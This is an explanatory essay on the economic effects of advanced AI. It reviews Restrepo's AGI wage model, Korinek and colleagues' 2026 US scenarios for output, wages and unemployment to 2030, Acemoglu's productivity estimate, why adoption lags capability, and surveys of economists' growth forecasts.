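Finally, the model has only one household. If workers and owners were separate, the outcome would depend on transfers, which take a smaller share of output as the economy grows. In a fully automated economy with a capital stock of 9, topping wages up from 0.50 to their starting level of 1.40 would take 18 percent of output. After ten more years of growth at 18 percent a year, it would take about 3 percent. This would protect workers at a much lower cost than holding back automation forever, but only if the owners of capital can be made to pay.

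### Restrepo's account of work after AGI

Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, drops the one-for-one convention in his chapter for the NBER volume. In his model, each kind of work needs its own amount of computing power, or compute. AGI means that this amount is finite for all work, including physical and social work. Machines can then do everything in principle, but using them may still cost too much.

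Which work people keep doing depends on whether the economy can grow without more of that work. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if growth would stall, or the work's price would rise without limit, unless people or machines did more of it. Producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, and might include hospitality, crafts, design and perhaps academic economics. As compute grows without limit, machines take on all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not do enough of it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, because compute is worth more when used for other work.

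The cost of compute also limits wages. If reproducing an hour of a therapist's work takes compute that could earn $30 in another use, a therapist cannot earn more than $30 an hour in the long run. Where people and machines do the same work, people earn exactly this replacement cost, based on the most compute-intensive work they can do. Jobs that survive AGI are not necessarily well paid. People in supplementary work that is not automated earn less than the replacement cost, since otherwise automating that work would be profitable.

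In Restrepo's basic model, output grows as fast as compute while wages level off, so the labour share goes to zero, though this could take decades. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the economy's computers. If reproducing a person's work took as much compute as a brain performs, reproducing the work of eight billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times the compute that exists now. The upper limit on the labour share would fall to one half only when compute had grown by that factor. At the average pace since 2007, a thousandfold increase in 18 years, that would take about 30 to 40 years. More efficient algorithms or faster construction of data centres would shorten the time.

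Whether wages fall during the transition depends on what holds automation back. If compute is the constraint, firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise throughout, although pay in particular occupations falls temporarily. If algorithms are the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and wages can drop suddenly. Automating the last task that a group of workers can do always cuts their pay, because their scarcity had kept it above the cost of compute. Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios are closer to this case, since advances in capability set the pace of automation and firms have cheap machines ready to use. In *Discussion*, a comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and capability to hold back others.

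Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group earn more after AGI than they did before it, in an economy with no compute and no automation. The argument is that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced in that earlier economy, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, which gives almost the same result for that comparison. The wage is 0.50 when machines do nothing and 0.50 again when they do everything. The collapse is a fall from the 1.40 that workers earn in between, when machines do much of the work but still depend on people.

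Thompson and colleagues make this objection, arguing that it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation gave way to full automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The separate-zone argument also fails if people in the zone have to compete with the AGI economy for land, energy or minerals. Restrepo accepts this but expects AGI to expand the supply of some of these resources as well.

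## What could AI do to output, wages and jobs in the United States by 2030?

The Anthropic Institute's 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues covers the period up to the start of 2030, whereas Korinek and Suh follow the economy until machines can do everything. Even in the most extreme of the paper's three scenarios, people still do most of their present work at the start of 2030. Depending on the assumptions, AI adds between 1.6 and 32.4 percent to US output by then, and unemployment stays near 4 percent or climbs to almost 12 percent. Average wages are higher than they would be without AI in all three scenarios, but in the extreme one office workers earn less and nearly all of the gain in output goes to the owners of capital.

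### What the scenarios assume

The model has two groups of workers. The first group, 62.4 percent of US workers, has cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). The second is everyone else, from electricians to cooks, and in the model AI cannot do any of their tasks.

Korinek and colleagues treat each task as many instances. Reviewing contracts is a task, and each contract is one instance, so a law firm may use AI for one contract and not for the next. This lets the economists separate what AI can do from how much people use it. Each scenario has seven assumptions, five about AI and two about how hard it is for people to change occupations.

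| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: share of instances in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per instance, in logarithms | 0.30 (35% more productive) | 0.45 (57%) | 0.80 (123%) |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
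| Effectiveness of searching for work in the other group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

A search effectiveness of 0.17 means that when a laid-off accountant looks for work as an electrician, an hour of searching is as effective as about ten minutes spent looking for another office job. At 0.04, it is as effective as less than three minutes.

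Some of these numbers are based on data. The 0.17 comes from how often unemployed Americans switched between the two groups in the 2010s. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987. After that, there were about half as many new tasks as automated ones, which is the ratio the modest scenario uses. Field trials and studies of leading firms support gains of 0.30 to 0.45 per instance. Anthropic estimated 1.6 from conversations with its Claude models, and even the extreme scenario uses only half of that. The values for 2030 are still assumptions. All three scenarios begin in mid-2026 with AI performing about 1.4 percent of human tasks.

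The extreme scenario is milder in the paper than in Anthropic's companion piece, which describes AI as better than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks and doing nearly all of them autonomously. In the paper, AI can affect 80 percent of cognitive work in 2030, but people use it for only 60 percent of that. AI therefore takes part in 48 percent of all cognitive work, including about 43 percent that it does alone, and slightly more than half is still done without AI.

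### From tasks to output

A single multiplication gives most of the effect on total factor productivity (TFP):

TFP gain ≈ tasks affected × diffusion × gain per instance × labour share

For the extreme scenario, this is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144

The first two numbers give the 30 percent of human tasks that AI performs. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the average gain over all human tasks, and multiplying by 0.6 adjusts for labour's 60 percent share of production costs. The result is in logarithms and corresponds to a rise of 15.5 percent, compared with 13.4 percent in the full model. The shortcut overstates the gain because tasks are complements. As AI makes some tasks cheaper, they take up a smaller part of total spending, so further savings on them matter less. For small changes, the shortcut closely matches the full model. Both give 0.7 percent in the modest scenario, while in the substantial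 scenario the shortcut gives 3.3 percent and the full model gives 3.1 percent.

The formula doesn't include the share of work that AI does alone. A given saving raises productivity by the same amount whether AI helps a worker or replaces one, but when AI replaces the worker, the payment for the task goes to the machine's owner instead.

GDP rises by more than TFP because people also add capital. The extreme scenario has 56 percent more capital in 2030 than the economy would have without AI. By a rough calculation, the extra capital alone raises output by a little over 20 percent, and higher unemployment lowers it by 4 or 5 percent.

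| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
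| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |

In the modest scenario, AI gives the economy about ten extra months of ordinary growth over four years. This is slightly more than Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which is among the lowest in the literature. The substantial scenario matches what banks and consulting firms forecast in 2023, and its growth rate of 5.4 percent would exceed the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The extreme scenario has no historical precedent. If its growth rate lasted, income per person would double every five years, compared with every 35 years over the past century. The three paths stay close together until the end of 2027, and almost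 all the difference between them arises in the last two years.

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of national income falls to 45 percent, for two reasons. First, AI takes over 27 percent of what people do, work that used to earn them 16 percent of national income. AI makes these tasks so much cheaper that spending on them falls by a third, so only about 11 percent of income moves to capital. That would leave labour with 49 percent. Second, the economy needs far more capital, which raises the return on capital and lowers labour's share by another 4 percentage points.

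The starting value of 60 percent for workers' share of income is conventional. Axios reports that the US share was 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. Published measures differ in what they count as labour income, so the two figures may not conflict. Using 53 percent in the formula would lower the TFP gain in the extreme scenario from 0.144 to 0.127.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

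When AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. If that wage immediately fell to the level at which firms would keep everyone, nobody would have to leave. Korinek and colleagues assume that it falls slowly, closing half of the gap to that level each year, and that firms lay off the workers they don't want at the wage they still pay. Those workers then look for jobs in both groups of occupations.

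Meanwhile, demand for the other group's work rises. For example, AI can produce building designs and permit applications more quickly, but it can't lay bricks, so builders become the bottleneck and their pay goes up. In the extreme scenario, they earn a third more than they would without AI, partly because few office workers move into their line of work. By 2030, nearly 14 percent of all workers have lost their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them have found new ones, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). In the substantial scenario, about 2.5 percent of workers have to move to other work, and most have done so by 2030.

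How much of the damage takes the form of unemployment depends on how fast wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues say there is no agreed value for this speed, and they run the extreme scenario with several.

| How fast the cognitive wage adjusts | Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Half the gap each year (main case) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
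| A quarter of the gap each year | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

The headline unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that cognitive workers lose. Evidence supports both ends of the range. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who stay in their jobs, and if real wages fell only through inflation, closing a large gap would take about a decade. But the pay of new hires follows productivity closely. The main case falls between these two ends, on the argument that pay cuts become more common when a shock is large and obviously permanent, as they did in 2009 and 2020.

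### Who gains in the extreme scenario

Suppose GDP in 2030 would be 100 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 132. Workers still receive about 60, while owners receive almost 73, or 81 percent more than they would without AI. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls from about 37 to 26, because there are fewer jobs and each pays less, while total pay in other occupations rises by nearly the same amount.

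The economy as a whole gains almost three times as much as cognitive workers lose, which is more than enough to compensate them. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensation would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, and that everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. If the owners of capital paid for all of it, they would give up about 16 percent of their income and still have far more than without AI.

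Nothing in the model ensures that these payments are made. Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers on this scale would be unprecedented as a response to new technology, and that the American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports mostly went without compensation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more hopeful. He told NPR that growth this fast would give governments options that are "unimaginable today", and that they "should get ready to spend".

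Transfers become much harder to afford under what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, in which AI replaces many people without making production much cheaper. Korinek and colleagues work out a case in which AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, while capital expands slowly. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

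### Why wages do not collapse in this model

The average wage here rises even when AI transforms the economy, and it would rise further if capital had more time to grow. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, in which wages eventually collapse.

A gain in productivity has to go to workers or to owners of capital. To a first approximation, and starting from a labour share of 60 percent,

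0.6 × rise in the wage + 0.4 × rise in the return to capital = TFP gain

In the long run, people keep investing until the return to capital falls back to its original level. The second term is then zero, and the whole gain goes to wages. There won't have been enough time for that by 2030, so some of the gain goes to the owners of existing capital. If their return rises enough, the wage falls.

Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. They admit that this is more than five years of saving at past rates would produce, but argue that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. The results of the extreme scenario are very different with other values for this response.

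| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP, compared with no AI | Average wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% (main case) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

The higher average wage in the extreme scenario therefore depends on capital as much as on AI, and it may be too optimistic. The model doesn't link the return on capital to the growth rate, and Korinek and colleagues note that such a link could raise the return substantially. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so investors might have to offer them a higher return, which would leave less for wages.

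Capital can keep wages from falling only while some work still needs people. In the 2026 model, some work always does, because 37.6 percent of human tasks are outside the cognitive occupations and AI can't do them. The paper's equations can be used to calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work by itself, assuming the extreme scenario's gain of 0.80 and full employment. The average wage would be about 2.4 times its level without AI if capital were unlimited, but about 16 percent below that level with the main case's supply of capital.

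Korinek and Suh assume that AGI also takes over physical and personal jobs, so in their model no amount of capital can keep wages from collapsing. In the 2026 scenarios, the average wage rises while most human work has not yet been automated, so the rise is not evidence against a later collapse.

### What Americans expect

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the paper in August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, and whether it would work alone. It also asked how long a person who lost a job to AI would need to find one in a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues turned each person's answers into inputs and ran the model on them.

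The median results are close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, growth of 5.3 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent. Anthropic gives rounder figures, 10 percent for GDP and 5 percent for unemployment, and puts about a tenth of respondents near the extreme scenario. Opinions differ widely, with the middle half of respondents implying GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent think AI saves no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent think it at least halves the time.

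Fifty-two percent of respondents expect that by 2030 AI will be able to run a small online business profitably without employees, and 39 percent expect that it will have made a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Another 40 percent say AI will never make such a discovery. Only 53 percent think AI can already write routine business emails as well as a professional, so many respondents probably know little about current systems.

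The model calculated the figures for growth, wages and unemployment from the survey answers. The survey didn't ask about any of the three, so the 5.3 percent growth figure is not a public forecast. The model used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey left out, such as the number of new tasks and the supply of capital, which pulls the results towards that scenario. The results also come from only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, partly because Morning Consult asked many of the others about 2027 instead of 2030.

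The measure of capability is the weakest part. Each of the eight tasks counts for the same amount of knowledge work, so a Nobel-winning discovery has the same weight as writing emails. The median respondent expects AI to manage six of the eight, which Korinek and colleagues translate into 71 percent of knowledge work. But the median cognitive worker in the survey expected AI to be able to do tasks that fill 27 percent of their own working hours. With that figure, AI could do about 17 percent of all human tasks, less than in the modest scenario. Workers may overestimate how hard their own jobs are to automate, or the lower figure may be more accurate because they know their jobs better than they know AI.

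### What the reviewers criticised

About seventeen outside economists commented on a draft, among them Acemoglu, David Autor, Pascual Restrepo and Emi Nakamura. Several said that AI could raise the return to capital, and several said that wages in exposed and unexposed occupations could diverge. In response, the scenarios now include both effects, each of which makes the results worse for cognitive workers. Anthropic lists other objections as unresolved. It agrees that many are limitations of the model and plans to address many in later versions.

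The model has only two kinds of worker and doesn't track individuals. In the model, a laid-off accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, which in the extreme scenario is a third higher than it would be without AI. In reality, people who lose a job typically earn 10 to 20 percent less in the next one, and the losses are largest for those who change occupation. The model therefore probably understates what displaced workers lose. Some jobs are also hard to place in either group. Anthropic's companion piece lists nursing as a less exposed job that coders might move into, but the paper classifies nurses as cognitive workers.

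Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. If AI makes software much cheaper, customers may want so much more of it that firms hire more programmers. The model cannot produce this result because it never creates more than one new task for each automated one, and it assumes that when a task becomes cheaper, the extra demand takes up only part of the labour saved. The decline in cognitive employment is therefore partly assumed, although its size depends on the scenario.

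The model also has no recessions. It calculates how much the economy can produce, on the assumption that all of it will be bought. Nolan (2026) criticises this assumption in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Laid-off workers normally spend less, which leads to more layoffs, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot generate this spiral. Total labour income hardly changes in the extreme scenario, so a general slump isn't inevitable, but income moves from salaried households to owners of capital, who tend to spend less of it. The model also leaves out the demand that building data centres would add. Unemployment could therefore be higher or lower than the table shows, though a slump seems the greater danger if layoffs come as fast as in the extreme scenario.

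The scenarios also leave out catastrophic risks, political resistance to AI and rapid advances in robotics. The robotics omission is largely why Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030. Capable robots would first hurt the people who do best in the extreme scenario, and would close off the occupations that office workers are supposed to move into.

More than one reviewer thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up research. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.61 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. The figure is small because research in the model receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a GDP that is a third larger funds about a third more research. Ideas also become harder to find as they accumulate. Even a permanent increase in research of that size would raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent, over decades.

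Korinek and colleagues reply that their figure is probably a lower bound. In the model, new ideas make people more productive but never improve AI, so self-improving AI can affect the result only through the assumed gain per instance. The model therefore assumes the effects of faster AI research, and the 0.61 percent figure is little evidence of how large they might be. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would likely require AI that improves itself.

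Some reviewers called the extreme scenario a thought experiment, but Korinek and colleagues say that nobody can rule out any of the three scenarios today. One reviewer, Ben Moll, has bet that US GDP per person will not grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner staked $240,000 and three opponents staked $60,000, which makes the bet fair if the probability of such growth is 20 percent. Under the extreme scenario, Moll would lose about four years before the deadline, because the scenario's growth rate, which is expressed as a difference in logarithms, is equivalent to roughly 16 percent per person.

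Two people at Anthropic also expect slower change than in the extreme scenario or the company's most dramatic forecasts. According to Fortune (2026), Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, accepts that self-improving AI could in principle produce something like the "singularity" that Anthropic's chief executive fears, but doubts that it will come as soon or be as large as the chief executive has predicted. Clark told NPR that he expects the technology to get "really, really good" but to spread through the economy more slowly than people think.

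## Why do many economists expect slow change even if AI becomes very capable?

Some economists expect slow change because they think AI will be worth using for only a small part of work over the next decade. Others accept that AI may soon be able to do most work, but expect firms, regulators and customers to take much longer to use it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, holds both views and has made a numerical estimate based on them.

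### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years:

TFP gain = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

AI can affect tasks worth 20 percent of GDP, and automating them is profitable in 23 percent of cases, which leaves tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP. AI cuts labour costs in those tasks by 27 percent, and because labour makes up 53.5 percent of their value, they become about 14.4 percent cheaper. The total saving equals 0.66 percent of GDP over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

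The last step uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. Under this theorem, a cost saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity by the percentage saving multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. If accounting makes up 1 percent of GDP and becomes 14 percent cheaper, the economy can produce 0.14 percent more with the same people and machines. It doesn't matter where the freed accountants go, because in a well-functioning market an extra worker is worth about as much in one job as in another. The theorem is exact only for small changes.

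The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a result ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
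| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel are more optimistic than Acemoglu about every input, and these differences multiply together, so no single input explains the gap. Acemoglu's total is almost the same as the one the modest scenario reaches in six years, by 2030.

Acemoglu then lowers the estimate by about a quarter, because the experiments behind it covered easy tasks. A task is easy if anyone can tell whether the result is right, as with boiling an egg or writing a standard piece of code. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on a patient's history in complicated ways and there is no large collection of correct diagnoses to learn from. An AI system can still learn from doctors' decisions, but without a clear measure of success it can't identify the best doctors, so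 Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average one.

The estimate also leaves out effects that could matter more than cost savings, because Acemoglu assumes that within ten years AI will neither greatly improve science nor create highly productive new tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that a paper about AI's overall effect on the economy shouldn't set aside the most important sources of that effect. That seems right, so 0.66 percent is better read as an estimate of savings on existing work than as a forecast of AI's total effect.

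### What has changed since 2024

The 20 percent figure comes from a 2023 study of the language models of that time and is now almost certainly too low. According to MIT News, Acemoglu told the Washington Post that there was "an acceleration" in late 2025 and early 2026, and that AI agents are much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks.

The 23 percent figure was weak from the start because it comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology. More capable models should have raised it, but firms still make little use of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper with data up to about June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent pickup in US productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

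The 27 percent saving has held up better. In logarithms it is about 0.31, close to the bottom of the range that Korinek and colleagues take from field trials.

Changing one input doesn't make the result large. If AI could affect 40 percent of GDP instead of 20, the gain would be 1.3 percent over ten years. If the share worth automating also doubled, the gain would be 2.7 percent. Even if every task were worth automating, a saving of 27 percent would give only about 14 percent. This helps explain why Acemoglu said in June 2026 that for really huge gains from automation, "we really, really need something close to AGI" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Someone who expects such gains has to believe that AI will do most work at a small fraction of what that work costs now.

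In the same interview, Acemoglu still expected AI to automate about 5 percent of tasks and raise TFP by 0.55 percent, which would raise GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent once extra investment is included. Two months earlier, he had rejected predictions of widespread automation within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In a July essay, which appeared in Chinese in *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (虎嗅网, 2026), he again put the share of work that AI could fully replace within ten years below 5 percent. By October he was calling AI "potentially very important and transformative" in a debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026).

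Acemoglu now thinks AI can do more than he previously believed, but his ten-year estimate of its economic effect is roughly the same, even though the ten years now end in 2036 rather than 2034. These views are consistent only if the new abilities are mostly in tasks he had already counted, such as coding, or if adoption lags far behind ability.

### Why use lags behind ability

Acemoglu's July essay gives speech recognition as an example of such a lag. In 1997 the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95 percent accurate, yet consumers gained almost nothing from the technology for two decades because of company takeovers, badly chosen markets and incompatible software. That accuracy was also less useful than it sounds, because someone had to find the roughly twenty mistakes in a 400-word letter.

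Firms also have to reorganise. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took decades. An insurance company can likewise give every employee an AI assistant and settle claims no faster if each claim still waits a week for the same three approvals.

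Reorganising to use AI costs a firm money before it earns any. The firm has to clean up its data, connect AI to its old software and retrain its staff, and meanwhile it pays for both the old way of working and the new one. Measured productivity can therefore stay flat or fall even when the reorganisation is going well.

Regulation slows adoption most where mistakes are dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that adoption in some fields runs decades behind invention, and that safety is a major reason. Liability can also slow adoption, even without rules specific to AI. A hospital that has to pay for a missed tumour will want a radiologist to check the AI's findings. If a scan takes ten minutes to read and six minutes to check, the hospital saves 40 percent of the radiologist's time, however fast or cheap the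 AI becomes, until it trusts the system enough to stop checking.

Finally, the work that AI doesn't do makes up a larger share of the economy as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose AI makes half of all work free and the people who did it move to the other half. Output quadruples with the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, but only doubles if the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. Either gain is enormous, but it happens only once. A doubling spread over forty years adds less than 2 percentage points to annual growth, and growth after that depends entirely on the half that AI doesn't do.

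These mechanisms can slow change even if AI is very capable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think the pace of societal change will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so a large number of new drug candidates would mostly have to wait for trials.

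Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the queue as fixed, though. They ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as something technology must fit around. On this view, slow change is partly a choice. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is much the same as Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

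The main uncertainty is whether AI can speed up reorganisation. A new company built around AI has no old approval steps to remove, and if its costs are much lower, its competitors have to adapt or close. AI also reaches users over an internet that already exists, whereas electricity needed new wires and often new buildings. The old lags are therefore probably too long to be a good guide for office work. They are a better guide for drugs, power plants and anything else that has to be tested or built in the physical world.

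### What economists forecast

Until recently it was hard to tell whether economists who predicted small effects doubted that AI would advance much or that its advances would have large effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about AI's progress and its effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and participants were paid.

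Everyone judged how likely three descriptions of AI in 2030 were:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, helps run laboratories that make rapid advances, and drives taxis anywhere a person could.
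- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days and outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 percent, the middle scenario 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving slow progress 45 percent and rapid progress 13 percent. The answers predate most of 2026, and the same people might consider slow progress less likely today.

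Economists thus saw a 61 percent chance of at least moderate progress, yet their median forecast for US growth was 2.5 percent a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, close to the recent average of 2.4 percent. The later forecast is fairly optimistic, because an ageing population would normally slow growth, and two official long-run forecasts for the late 2040s are only 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The typical economist in the survey is also more optimistic than Acemoglu. The median forecast for TFP growth up to 2030 is 1.2 percent a year, compared with 0.97 percent recently. If AI accounts for that whole increase, it adds about three times as much as Acemoglu estimates.

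Karger and colleagues then asked people to assume that AI progress would be rapid.

| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
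| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Reports of the study give both 3.5 and "around 4" percent for growth under rapid progress. The 3.5 percent is the economists' median for 2045–2049. The higher figure is for growth by 2050 and comes from the abstract, where Karger and colleagues attribute it to "experts", apparently meaning economists and AI experts together.

Economists expect larger changes in other measures if progress is rapid. They expect 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62 percent now, and attribute about 10 million of the lost workers to AI. They expect labour's share of income to fall from 55 to 45 percent, while AI experts expect it to fall to 40 percent. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth, a level the United States last reached in 1939. But they expect unemployment of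 only 6 percent, so they seem to expect people to leave the workforce rather than search for jobs they can't find.

These are the views of a small and unusual group. About 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and only two of the economists belong to the "well-known" group that includes Nobel laureates. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of economists, which changed the results little. But weighting cannot correct for a special interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

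### Why rapid progress adds so little growth

In Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18 percent a year once machines can do everything. Even the extreme scenario for 2030, which has no capable robots, implies average growth of roughly 7 or 8 percent a year over 2025–2029. By contrast, economists who assumed both brilliant software and capable robots forecast growth of 3.3 percent.

Part of the difference is timing, since the rapid description applies to the end of 2030, a year after the first forecast period ends. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the descriptions covered AI's abilities and not its adoption. They counted AI as having an ability if it was as cheap and reliable as a person, so an AI could meet that standard and still save an employer nothing at first.

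In the study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the reason economists gave most often was slow and uneven adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also pointed to shortages of energy and chips, the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, trade wars and an ageing population. A low growth forecast can reflect an expectation of large changes, since some economists thought very capable AI might lower GDP by causing unrest, war or an existential catastrophe, or because large numbers of people would stop working.

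Slow adoption explains economists' growth forecast for the 2020s well but their forecast for the 2040s poorly, because a lag only postpones growth. If firms needed twenty years to make full use of the AI of 2030, much of the benefit would arrive in the 2040s, and growth should then be unusually high. But the economists' median forecast rises only from 3.3 to 3.5 percent.

Bottlenecks would also have to be very severe to explain these forecasts. In the economists' rapid case, GDP in 2050 is 25 percent larger than in their ordinary forecast, with about 6 percent fewer workers, so each worker produces roughly a third more. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI could achieve this by making just 13 percent of all work free. If the economy needed tasks in fixed proportions, making 25 percent free would be enough. Yet respondents had been told to imagine AI that surpasses people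 in most tasks. The comparison is rough, because the ordinary forecast already includes some benefit from AI. It also leaves out the extra machines people would build, which would raise output further.

Some of their other answers suggest that many economists never fully accepted this premise. They expect white-collar jobs to make up 20 percent of the labour force in 2050 if progress is rapid, only slightly less than the 22 percent they expect otherwise. Their ranking of which occupations will grow by 2030 is also nearly the same in both cases. And they expect generative AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours in 2050, which describes a tool used by a limited number of people, whereas machines in the formal models act as additional workers.

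Anchoring on history is probably another reason economists expect slow change. Karger and colleagues showed respondents past data, and several economists argued that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will progress rapidly, but a weaker reason to expect ordinary growth if it does, because no economy has ever had such capable machines. The respondents' written reasons don't show how much they anchored, since someone who anchors on the past will naturally cite it as an argument.

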